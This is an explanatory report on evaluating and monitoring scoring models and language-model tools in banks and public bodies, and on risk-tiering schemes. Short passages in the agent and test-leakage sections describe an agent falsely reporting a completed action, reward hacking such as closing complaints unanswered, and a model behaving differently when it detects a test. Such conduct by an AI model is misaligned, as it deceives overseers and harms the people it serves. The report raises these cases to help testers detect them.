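A challenger model is a second model that scores the same cases as the one in use, which banks call the champion. In shadow running, the challenger's scores don't affect any decisions, and the bank compares the two models once outcomes arrive. Before then, it can track how often the models disagree. If they disagree about 3% of applicants in January and 9% in June, something has probably changed. The disagreement rate doesn't show which model is wrong, and two models built on the same past loans may both miss a new problem.

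Shoeibi and colleagues trained new models on 2016 loans and compared them with the 2013 models on other loans from 2016. The new models' AUC was only 0.008 to 0.016 higher. A bank in that position would gain little ranking power by replacing its model, so it would make sense to try recalibration first.

Alternatively, the bank can let the challenger decide a small share of real cases. This exposes some customers to a less proven model, but it is the only way for the bank to learn about people the challenger accepts and the champion would refuse.

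### Fraudsters who adapt

Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 card payments in March, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model used to detect 80% of fraud and now detects 70%, so it misses 300 fraudulent payments instead of 200.

Most of the bank's figures hardly change. The extra errors lower overall accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. If the model normally flags 5,000 payments and those 100 drop out, the flagged share falls from 0.50% to 0.49%, and a PSI calculated on flagged and unflagged payments is about 0.000002. The bank may notice that its staff confirmed 700 frauds in March instead of the usual 800, but a drop in attempted fraud could produce the same count. If fraudsters had made only 875 attempts and the model still detected 80% of them, staff would also have confirmed 700.

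The bank can tell these cases apart only when customers dispute payments, which will reveal 300 missed frauds in the bad case and 175 in the good one. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains that cardholders first have to notice that someone has misused their card and then file a dispute. Many do so within days or weeks, though *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the delay at 30 to 180 days. Solozobov reports that payment firms commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model. A bank that waited 120 days would have its March figure at the end of July. At a million payments a month, about 500 extra frauds would have got through by then in the bad case.

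Random reviews can reveal the decline sooner, but they need to be large. Even after the decline, only about 3 in 10,000 of the payments that the model lets through are fraudulent, so staff would have to check about 33,000 to find ten frauds. Oversampling payments that scored just below the cut-off is more efficient, but it misses frauds to which the model gives very low scores.

Fraudsters make drift faster because they deliberately target the model's weak points, whereas a recession changes how borrowers behave without being aimed at the credit score. A fraudster can try several kinds of payment, see within seconds which ones go through, and repeat those, while the bank may need weeks to learn that they were fraudulent. Successful methods also tend to resemble ordinary spending, so the model's inputs may look normal while detection gets worse.

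Solozobov tested how much drift a bank could detect without outcomes by adding artificial drift to a public set of about 590,000 online transactions. A combination of indicators detected every case in which the inputs changed, but none in which only the link between inputs and fraud changed. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025), a paper from American Express, proposes a more powerful method for very large datasets. Better methods can detect subtler drift, but only if it changes the inputs or scores.

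Some firms therefore design their systems to change often. *FraudFox* (2026) describes a system that lets online retailers adjust the weight of each fraud indicator as fraudsters adapt, and allow for changes in the number of investigators. Its developers report that losses fell after they put it into use, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

Borrowers sometimes learn to manipulate a credit score. In *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a data scientist at a large Kenyan bank recalls that customers could raise their credit limits by moving money through their accounts more often. The bank responded by basing 85% of the final score on credit bureau data and 15% on its internal score.

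### Differences between groups

The adverse impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by that of another group, usually the one with the highest rate. If a bank approves 60% of group A and 51% of group B, the ratio is 51/60 = 0.85. Under the "four-fifths rule", which comes from US guidance on hiring, a ratio below 0.8 means the difference is large enough to matter. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) also requires the difference to be statistically significant. With only 20 applicants in group B, one more approval would raise its rate by five percentage points.

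An update can improve accuracy and worsen the ratio. In the invented example below, 1,000 people apply from each group, and 700 in group A and 600 in group B would repay. A decision is correct if the bank approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who wouldn't.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 600 | 650 |
| Approved in group B | 510 | 455 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.85 | 0.70 |
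| Correct decisions in group A | 740 | 830 |
| Correct decisions in group B | 730 | 745 |
| Overall accuracy | 73.5% | 78.8% |
| Refused in group A but would have repaid | 180 | 110 |
| Refused in group B but would have repaid | 180 | 200 |

The new model is more accurate for both groups. In group A, it approves 70 more people who would repay and refuses 20 more who would default. In group B, it refuses 35 more people who would default, but also 20 more who would repay. This could happen if the new model relies on a long credit history, which people in group B are less likely to have. The bank would see the ratio fall within weeks, but because of selective labels it would never see the figures in the last two rows of the table.

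The bank may have options other than these two models. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that there are often many equally accurate models, some of which treat groups more equally than others. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that some financial institutions consider alternatives whose accuracy is within one or two percentage points of the original's. By that standard, a third model with 77% accuracy and a ratio of 0.82 would be a serious candidate.

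The ratio has recently become less important in US lending law. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test", which concerns unequal results rather than intent, from its main fair-lending regulation, effective 21 July 2026. In October, two organisations sued over the changes, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Mortgage lenders can still be liable for unequal results under the Fair Housing Act, and other lenders can be liable under some state laws.

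A bank can also watch for changes too gradual to notice in any single month. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tests CUSUM (cumulative sum), which tracks the difference between two groups' approval rates, adds any excess over 0.11 to a running total, and sends an alert once the total passes 0.1. If the difference stays at 0.13, the total grows by 0.02 each month and the alert comes in the sixth month. The paper tests CUSUM only on simulated drift, so the method's false-alarm rate at a real bank is unknown.

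## Testing language-model tools with an evaluation harness

An evaluation harness is software that runs a fixed set of test cases through a tool, grades the answers and compares the results with the baseline. Someone has to write down the right answers in advance because, unlike a bank that eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, an agency may never learn which of its chatbot's answers were wrong. Staff can rerun the tests after every change and on a schedule in between.

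*govuk-chat-evaluation* describes the evaluation harness for GOV.UK Chat. Each test starts with a dataset of user inputs and expected outputs. The harness sends the inputs to GOV.UK Chat and compares the actual outputs with the expected ones. Separate tests cover separate parts of the tool. For example, one part sorts messages into greetings, requests for advice and questions that published guidance can answer, so its test cases pair each message with the correct label. If that test passes but the answers are still poor, the fault probably lies in the tool's search or in how it writes answers.

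### Building a harness

The best test cases come from the institution's own work, such as chatbot logs or, before launch, emails and call records with personal details removed. A random sample represents everyday use. Staff can add rare cases in which a mistake would do serious harm, but they should score those separately, because including extra hard cases makes everyday accuracy look lower than it is.

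Some cases have a single expected answer, such as "one month", but others need grading rules. For example, the rules might require an answer about reporting a change of address to give the deadline, link to the right form, and not promise that payments will continue. The Government Digital Service (GDS) grades GOV.UK Chat on six criteria: whether answers stick to the retrieved guidance, whether they address the question, accuracy, completeness, consistency, and the risk of inappropriate content. Each new version had to aim to improve on at least one criterion without getting worse on another.

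A benefits agency might make these choices:

| Part of the harness | The agency's choice |
|---|---|
| Cases | 400 questions drawn at random from last year's logs, plus 30 in which a wrong answer could cost someone their home |
| Grading | A list of facts that each answer must include or must not include |
| Baseline | The March results, saved with the answers, model version, instructions, guidance pages and grader |
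| Runs | Five per case |
| Thresholds | Investigate if accuracy falls by two points or more; fail the version if it gets any of the 30 serious cases wrong |
| Rule on failure | The tool owner keeps the old version, or sends these questions to staff if the supplier has withdrawn it |

Running each case five times reduces the effect of randomness. If the chatbot answers a question correctly 80% of the time, two single runs will disagree 32% of the time. If the agency instead marks a case as correct when at least three of five answers are correct, two sets of five runs will disagree only about 11% of the time. The agency should also record the share of individual answers that are correct, because each member of the public gets only one answer, and for this question one person in five gets a wrong one.

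The agency has to set the thresholds before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to choose ones that the tool passes. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), government testing bodies from several countries agree that evaluators should specify what they are testing for before they develop or run a test. In *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a voluntary framework for UK public bodies, Boban (2025) tells teams to write down target values when planning and to retest whenever the model or its data changes. Formal testing ends in a recommendation to deploy the tool, deploy it with conditions or rework it.

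### How a harness differs from a public benchmark

A public benchmark is a published set of questions that anyone can use to compare models. A harness tests one institution's tool, including its instructions, documents and filters, on that institution's cases. CitizenQuery-UK, from the Open Data Institute (ODI), is an open benchmark of questions citizens ask about government. It could help a council choose between two models, but it can't show whether the council's chatbot gives the right collection day for garden waste.

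Benchmarks for schools are at an early stage. The Incubator for AI, a UK government unit that builds AI tools, is developing national benchmarks for AI tutors in England. Its page *Building a Better Britain with AI* reports that 146 teachers are working on them, writing example classroom interactions and scoring criteria. According to *AI Classroom Tutors* (2026), the benchmarks should establish that a tool's technology meets minimum standards before a trial, but the Incubator does not intend schools to use them at this stage to decide which tools are suitable.

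Institutions can use existing open-source software to run their tests. AISI released its framework, Inspect, as open source in April 2024. Inspect can test conversations with several turns and models that use other software, and it can use a model to grade answers. Boban suggests that UK departments consider it. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI maintains another open tool, the Language Model Evaluation Harness. It is mainly for running models through published benchmarks, but users can add their own tests. A school with a finished tutoring product may have no way to connect it to either tool. In that case, a teacher would have to type in the test cases by hand, or the school would have to ask the product company to run them.

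### When 26 answers turn wrong

Suppose the agency runs its 400 everyday cases through the old and new versions of its chatbot.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 342 | 26 | 368 |
| Old version wrong | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| Total | 356 | 44 | 400 |

Accuracy has fallen from 92% to 89%. McNemar's test estimates whether chance could explain the drop, using only the 40 cases that flipped. If the versions were equally good, about as many cases should turn from wrong to right as from right to wrong. With b cases newly wrong and c newly right, the statistic is

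(b − c)² / (b + c) = (26 − 14)² / 40 = 144/40 = 3.6

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 6% of the time (p ≈ 0.06). The drop therefore falls just short of statistical significance, which by convention requires p below 0.05, or here a statistic of at least 3.84.

That doesn't show that the new version is as good as the old one, because the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly no change to a drop of six points. Regardless of the p-value, the new version wrongly answers 26 questions that the old one got right. If eight of them concern the same deadline, the agency has found a specific fault it can fix.

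The test was also too small to detect a three-point drop reliably. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop d when a share f of the cases flips (80% "power"), the agency needs about

n = (1.96√f + 0.84√(f − d²))² / d²

cases. With f = 0.10 and d = 0.03, n is about 870. With 400 cases, the agency would detect such a drop slightly less than half the time. Using the same cases for both versions already helps a great deal: with separate sets of questions, it would need about 1,500 for each version.

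At the same rate of flips, a small school district with 100 marked essays would detect a three-point drop in its grading tool only about 15% of the time, and would reliably detect only drops of about nine points or more. Such a district would be mistaken to treat "not statistically significant" as a pass. It can instead read every essay that the tool used to grade correctly and now gets wrong, and investigate any drop larger than a size it chose beforehand. The benefits agency's two-point rule would trigger an investigation by chance about one time in eight, but reading a few dozen answers takes little time. Nine districts with the same product and similar marking schemes could also pool 100 essays each to get enough cases.

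### Human graders

People often disagree about the right answer. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) measured this disagreement in a test of Consult, a tool that sorts responses to public consultations into themes. The responses came from a consultation by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions on disability benefits and employment support. Two people separately reviewed each of 17,000 responses and chose identical themes for 65% of them. Another 70,738 responses had one reviewer each, and the reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of them.

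The Incubator also calculated F1 scores, which give credit for partial matches. If a reviewer assigns themes A and C and Consult assigns only A, recall is 0.5 because Consult found half the reviewer's themes, and precision is 1 because every theme it assigned matched one of the reviewer's. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67. The average F1 score was 0.816 between Consult and a reviewer, and 0.710 between two reviewers. The Incubator concluded that Consult performs at least as well as a human process.

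The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the reviewers saw Consult's themes before choosing their own. Suppose two reviewers each accept Consult's themes 73% of the time, independently, and never make the same change. They would then agree with each other only 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73), less often than either agrees with Consult, even if every change they make is an improvement. The two F1 scores also come from different phases of the evaluation, and between those phases policy experts gave more feedback on the list of themes. A stronger test would have had some reviewers assign themes without seeing Consult's.

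Results for responses submitted through a campaign website varied much more. In the double-review phase, Consult's F1 scores against human reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42, slightly below the reviewers' score of 0.48 against each other. In the single-review phase, its score was about 0.86. An institution whose tool's score almost doubled like this would need to find out whether the tool, the grading rules or the graders had changed before using either figure as a baseline.

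### Model graders

A language model can grade thousands of answers overnight, but it makes mistakes. It might, for example, fail a correct answer because it is much shorter than the expected one. GOV.UK Chat's harness can use Amazon's Nova models to grade answers written by Anthropic's Claude. A grader from another company may be less likely to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answers.

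Suppose a model grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones. In the 400-case example, it would pass about 356 of the old version's answers (0.95 × 368 + 0.20 × 32) and 347 of the new version's (0.95 × 356 + 0.20 × 44). The measured drop would be 9 cases instead of 12. If the agency had used accurate human graders in March and then switched to the model grader, the old version's score would have fallen from 368 to 356 with no change to the chatbot. This drop is as large as the one the new version actually caused.

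The agency can estimate both error rates by having people grade a random sample of the same answers without seeing the grading model's verdicts. The sample has to include answers the model passed, because otherwise the wrong answers it accepted will go unnoticed.

A supplier can update the grader too. Yu and colleagues found that a newer grader may agree with people more or less than the old one, depending on its instructions. Pinning the grader to a dated version delays the problem. When the agency has to change graders, it can run the old and new ones on the same saved answers. If the old grader passes 356 and the new one passes 340, the difference of 16 comes from the graders, because the answers are identical.

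### Test sets that go stale or leak

Expected answers go out of date when the rules change. DSIT reports that GOV.UK Chat searches about 100,000 pages, a number that changes daily. A harness with last year's benefit rates would mark a chatbot wrong for giving this year's. If each case records the page its answer comes from, staff can recheck the case when that page is edited. The questions also go out of date as the public starts asking about new schemes. An agency with 400 cases could replace 80 each year, and run the current version of the chatbot on both the old and new sets at the changeover to get a baseline for each.

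A test set leaks when the people or models under test gain access to it. A model company might train a new model on web pages that include the questions and answers, or a product company might tune its tool to cases a customer has shared. Scores then rise without any improvement for real users. GDS does not currently publish GOV.UK Chat's test questions, which protects them but prevents outsiders from repeating its measurements. An institution can share some cases with its supplier and keep others hidden. If a tool gets 95% of 300 shared cases right but only 85% of 100 hidden ones of similar difficulty, the shared set is probably no longer a fair test.

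A model may also behave differently if something in the prompt suggests a test. For example, every case in a school's test set might involve a pupil called "Jane Doe" who writes in perfect sentences. A student-support chatbot could respond carefully when Jane discloses self-harm but badly when a real pupil does so in a misspelled message. Using real questions with the identifying details changed makes this less likely. The school can also compare harness results with grades for similar live conversations. A large gap would suggest that the model behaves differently in tests, though it could also mean that the test cases are too easy.

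### Agents that act over many steps

An agent is a language-model tool that takes a series of actions, such as looking up a claimant's record, changing an address and sending a letter. Small error rates build up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, it will complete a 20-step task 82% of the time. At 95% per step, it will succeed only 36% of the time. Agents sometimes correct their own mistakes, so testers have to run whole tasks instead of multiplying step scores.

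A harness for agents needs a copy of the institution's systems with invented records, so that an agent's mistake during a test doesn't send anyone a real letter. Graders check the final state of those records as well as the agent's closing message, since an agent can report that it changed an address when it didn't. They also have to check the steps in between, because an agent might enter the right address after opening fifty other people's files.

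Agents can also meet a target in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Boban gives the example of a cleaning robot that exploits the scoring by staying near its charging dock instead of cleaning the floor. An agent scored on clearing a backlog of complaints might close them without answering them. Boban recommends testing agents over long unattended periods, checking that people can override them, and measuring how long a full shutdown takes and how often staff reverse the agent's decisions.

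### What live monitoring adds

A harness tests a tool only on the questions its builders included. During GOV.UK Chat's web pilot, the Government Digital Service (GDS) noticed that some people asked questions too ambiguous for the tool to answer confidently, and some got no answer at all. GDS then gave the tool the ability to ask users what they meant. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced the tool's release in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026. Its developers now have many more real questions to learn from.

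Reading a random sample of transcripts gives the best estimate of how often a tool fails in real use. GDS scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand in the web pilot. If 90% of the answers in a random sample of that size are accurate, the margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points. A random sample can still miss rare dangerous answers. If reviewers read 300 random answers and find none that are dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would have meant about 240 dangerous answers in the web pilot. Reviewers can find more problems by reading conversations that a filter flagged or a user disliked, but those conversations would give a biased estimate of the overall error rate.

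Because transcripts can contain personal data, GDS keeps GOV.UK Chat's questions and answers for only 12 months and limits access to approved members of its AI team. Complaints don't reliably show how often a tool fails, but staff can turn them into new test cases.

Staff corrections can show what kind of mistake a tool makes. In the single-review phase, Consult's reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so Consult probably misses themes more often than it wrongly adds them. If corrections fall, the tool may have improved or staff may have stopped checking. Consult's reviewers took a median of 19 seconds per response, although they spent longer on long ones. To find out whether staff are still checking, a manager could plant 20 known mistakes among ordinary outputs. If staff catch only 12, they are probably missing many real errors too.

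Corrections can also show that a tool still needs human review. *Insights* (2026), the Incubator's list of its publications, summarises an evaluation of Extract, which turns old planning documents into digital records. The Incubator analysed more than 400 records and found that Extract often produced a good draft but that users still had to check and correct it.

An institution can also try a new version on live cases without letting it affect anyone, much as banks run challenger models in the background. With a chatbot, the user sees the old version's answer, and staff later compare it with the new version's answer to the same question. This tests the new version on questions too recent to be in a test set. It works less well for long conversations, because the user's next question responds to the old version's answer. It also can't fully test an agent, whose later steps depend on the effects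 of its earlier ones.

### Testing services from governments and regulators

Small institutions may be able to use someone else's tests. In August 2025, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, launched USAi, a platform for trying models from several companies. According to FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025), each model goes through three evaluations before agencies can try it. These test whether the model is safe (for example, whether it produces hate speech), how well it answers questions, and how well it resists deliberate attacks. USAi also gives models bias scores and lets agencies compare them side by side. Each agency gets its own copy of the platform, and GSA can't see the usage data that other agencies collect.

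These tests cover the underlying models, so an agency still needs its own test cases to find out whether a tool applies the agency's rules correctly. GSA may offer more help with this. NIST has announced an agreement for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to help GSA develop ways to evaluate models in agencies' actual workflows on USAi.

MeriTalk (2026) reported that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year. GSA began charging for the platform in September. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026), a GSA official did not directly address the new fee, but argued that agencies benefit because GSA handles the "boring" work of buying and testing. There is little public evidence to judge this by. GSA's chief AI officer said in February that the public was owed some transparency about whether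 USAi was successful, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026). GSA (2026) lists its study of the trial as complete, but the page shows "Results coming soon" instead of findings. GSA did not register an analysis plan in advance, so readers won't be able to check whether it chose its measures before seeing the data.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide that draws on tests by more than 30 companies. Singapore's GovTech offers *Litmus*, a testing service for public-sector AI products that can run automatically whenever developers change their code. GovTech still labels Litmus a proof of concept.

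In UK finance, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) lets firms test AI services in real conditions under its supervision. Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's advanced analytics and data science unit, says firms get regulatory support and help from a technical partner, Advai. The first group started in October 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, according to Professional Paraplanner's *FCA announces second cohort for AI live testing* (2026). A second group started in April 2026 to test uses such as money-laundering detection and payments made by AI agents. FCA (2026) promised a report on good and poor practice later in the year. The FCA's evaluation of the live testing is due in the first quarter of 2027, according to its *FS25/5* (2025).

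## Sorting tools by risk

Most institutions don't have enough staff to run all these tests on every tool, so they can use risk tiers to decide how much testing, review and monitoring each one gets. Suppose an agency has 60 tools and 3,000 hours of reviewers' time a year. An equal split gives each tool 50 hours, which may be too little for a model that decides benefit claims and is far too much for a program that sorts help-desk tickets. With three tiers, the agency could spend 200 hours on each of 10 high-risk tools, 40 on each of 20 medium-risk tools, and about 7 on each of 30 low-risk tools.

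### Criteria that disagree

An institution can rank uses by how badly an error could hurt someone, how much the tool does without a person's approval (autonomy), how hard a mistake is to undo, how many people the tool affects, and how technically complex it is. These criteria often conflict. The table scores four invented uses on each criterion, from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

| Use | Consequence | Autonomy | Irreversibility | Scale | Complexity | Total |
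|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that gives opening hours | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Simple score that stops a benefit automatically | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Tool that summarises visa files for an officer | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Tool that suggests marks for weekly quizzes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The chatbot ties with the benefit score, although a chatbot error wastes a trip and an error in the benefit score may cause someone to lose their home. Without the complexity column, the benefit score comes first with 10 points and the chatbot drops to 8. Complexity still affects risk somewhat, because staff may find it harder to spot errors in a model they can't explain. But it mostly affects how to test a tool, not how much harm a mistake would do. An institution can also skip the points and put any use with severe consequences in the top tier.

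### Four official schemes

US federal agencies have one special label for AI, "high-impact." Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, applies it to AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with legal, binding or otherwise significant effects. These include effects on people's rights, safety, and access to credit, education or government services. An earlier memorandum had separate labels for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

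The 2025 memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as deciding benefit claims, detecting fraud against government services, and assessing the risk posed by people who want to enter the country. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the official.

A high-impact tool needs testing before launch, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and, where appropriate, a way for people to appeal. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the tool has to review the assessment. If a tool doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it unless the chief AI officer waives a requirement. To grant a waiver, the officer must find in writing that the requirement would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations, and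 must recertify the waiver every year.

The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in Annex III. In banking, the list covers AI "intended to be used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). In education, it includes admissions, evaluating what pupils have learned, and detecting cheating in tests. It also covers tools that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them.

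Article 6(3) exempts a listed tool that poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The exemption never applies if the tool profiles people. The supplier decides whether the exemption applies, but must still register the tool in an EU database, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of uses that are high-risk and uses that are not. The guidelines aren't binding, but Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach.

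The supplier of a high-risk tool must assess and document it before sale and monitor it afterwards. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its operation and keep its logs. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law regulates.

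Canada sorts tools with a points-based questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete it for each system that makes or supports decisions about clients. The questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, and the percentage score determines the system's impact level.

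| Level | Score | Typical effects | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief | The system may | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible | The system may | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | A person must | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | A person must | Treasury Board |

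The last two columns follow the directive's 2023 text. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability.

Adding up points across questions can understate a severe consequence. Questions about the system's impact are worth up to 52 points, and the question about the type of decision is worth up to 8. A project with full marks on both and none elsewhere would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, which puts it at only Level II. A real project that serious would probably gain points elsewhere, for instance by using personal data, but its total would have to more than double to reach Level IV.

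Safeguards can also lower a project's risk level. If a project earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards, the department deducts 15% from its risk score. A project with 90 risk points scores 53% and falls in Level III, where a person must make the final decision. The deduction brings it down to 76.5 points, or 45%, which puts it in Level II, where the system may decide alone. So the requirement for a human decision-maker, which may be the most important safeguard, can be removed because a project has good safeguards elsewhere.

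Not knowing an answer has a similar effect, because the instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option in that case. If the team doesn't know how the supplier trained the model, the same project could drop from 90 points to 82 (49%) and again land in Level II. A department could avoid this by treating unknown answers as high-risk until the supplier provides evidence.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a framework for its examiners in November 2026. Its illustrative tiering method is looser than the other schemes. A bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, how much authority to act the bank gives the tool, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors,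 including reversibility, the sensitivity of the data, and which systems the tool is allowed to use.

Uses with more serious consequences may warrant tighter limits on autonomy, closer human oversight and more independent validation, but a risk tier doesn't impose fixed duties. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. The framework mainly concerns generative AI and agents, since separate OCC guidance on model risk management already covers ordinary scoring models.

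### Hard cases

Suppose a bank froze a customer's account whenever its fraud model flagged a payment. In the earlier example, the model flagged 5,000 payments a month, of which 800 were fraudulent, so up to 4,200 honest customers a month would lose access to their money. Some might miss a rent payment before staff unfroze their accounts.

Under the EU Act, this use is probably not high-risk, because Annex III excludes fraud detection from its credit category. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* notes that life and health insurance have no such exclusion. M-25-21 doesn't apply to private banks, but a federal agency would have to presume that a similar score for benefit fraud was high-impact. The OCC's criteria suggest a high tier if the freeze is automatic and a lower one if the model only alerts staff. However, examiners would assess a conventional fraud score mainly under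 the older guidance.

The EU exclusion makes it easier for banks to stop fraud quickly, but a frozen account can do as much harm as a refused loan. A bank could put automatic freezes in its own top risk tier and review frozen accounts within hours, which wouldn't slow the model down.

A general office assistant can become high-risk through a new use, even if the software and contract stay the same. A school might approve one for drafting letters and put it in the bottom tier. If a teacher then pastes in 30 essays and asks for marks, the assistant is being used to evaluate what pupils have learned, which is on the EU's high-risk list. M-25-21 and the Canadian directive cover only federal bodies, so a local school has to look elsewhere for rules.

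Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* explains that an organisation in the EU that repurposes a general tool for a high-risk use takes on the supplier's duties. The school might then have to document a model it didn't build. Its duties are less clear if it never knew about the grading. If the teacher marks the essays first and uses the assistant only to look for inconsistencies, the Article 6(3) exemption might apply, provided the tool doesn't profile the pupils.

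A tool's recorded purpose can also be misleading. An immigration office might buy a tool for searching case files and list its purpose as "search". But the tool also summarises each file, and officers start deciding visa applications from the summary alone. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers a summary that helps an officer determine eligibility, even if the officer makes the final decision. Annex III of the EU Act covers tools that help authorities examine visa applications, but a supplier might argue that a summary is only preparatory.

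Under M-25-21, the tier depends on whether the summary is a principal basis for the decision. Human oversight alone doesn't settle this, according to the memorandum. According to *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from OPM, the US government's personnel agency, an output generally isn't a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. If that reading also holds for visas, the tier depends on whether officers do this. The office could check its logs to see how often officers opened the underlying documents. If they did so in only 30 of 100 cases, the summary was probably a principal basis for many of the other 70 decisions.

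The OCC says that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Suppose the agent pays 500 invoices a day, averaging $2,000 each, and a faulty rule sends 1% of the payments to the wrong account. That misdirects $10,000 a day until someone notices. The drafting model may make more mistakes, but they do little damage as long as staff read the drafts before using them.

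M-25-21 would not cover the riskier of these two systems even if a federal agency ran it, because the memorandum's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The Canadian directive can cover such software when the software replaces or assists human judgement. An institution that assigns tiers only to AI therefore needs another control for simple automation that moves money.

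### Objections to tiers

A risk tier applies to a particular use of a tool, and uses spread, as the teacher's grading did. If each tool were assigned the tier of its riskiest possible use, every AI office assistant would be in the top tier, and the tiers would no longer help the institution decide how to divide reviewers' time. The institution can instead limit which records each tool can open, and check the logs for unapproved uses. Searching the logs for words such as "essay" and "mark" would probably work better than random sampling, which can miss rare uses.

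Owners also have a reason to put their tools in a low tier. In the agency with 3,000 review hours, moving five tools from the bottom tier to the top would add nearly 1,000 hours. M-25-21 partly addresses this by making agencies publish a summary of each decision that a presumed high-impact use doesn't meet the definition. But if nobody recognises that a "search" tool belongs in a listed category, the agency will have no decision to publish. A stronger safeguard is to have people who don't own the tools reclassify a random sample of the low-tier ones. If they find that 2 of 10 belong higher, about 6 of the agency's 30 low-tier tools are probably in the wrong tier.

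Under M-25-21, an agency can run a pilot without the minimum practices if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still let people opt out where possible and apply the practices where practicable. The memorandum sets no maximum number of people or weeks. Agencies must still list pilots in their AI inventories, according to OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025).

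Someone who wrongly loses a benefit in a pilot is no better off than someone who loses it after launch. Canada's directive reflects this better than the exemption does, because it covers a pilot if the outputs contribute to decisions about real clients, but not a test on sample data. The argument for the exemption is that agencies need real-world evidence before deciding whether to keep a tool, and a full set of safeguards could cost more than a four-week trial. But agencies can still gather evidence without the full requirements by using shadow running, as banks do with challenger models.

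Small harms to many people can fall below every risk threshold. Suppose a tax chatbot answers 2 million questions a year and 1% of its answers cost someone $20 each, for a total loss of $400,000. A benefits model that wrongly withholds $4,000 from each of 50 people causes half that loss, but only the benefits model clearly has a significant effect on an individual. The chatbot may also fall outside M-25-21's definition because taxpayers, not the agency, act on its answers.

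The total alone shouldn't decide the tier, since losing $4,000 can lead to eviction and losing $20 rarely does. An institution could use two thresholds, one for the worst harm to a single person and another for the total across everyone affected. The benefits model would exceed the first and go in the top tier, while the chatbot would exceed the second and get more monitoring.

### When to assign a new tier

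In M-25-21, a "significant modification" is a change to a tool, or to how people use it, that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations or documentation misleading. Impact assessments must include a plan for reassessment after such a change. Canada's guide is more specific and says a department should treat a system as new if it upgrades the system's analytical capabilities, applies it to a different population or uses it for another service. Routine maintenance, security patches, minor retraining and moving the system unchanged to another host don't make it new.

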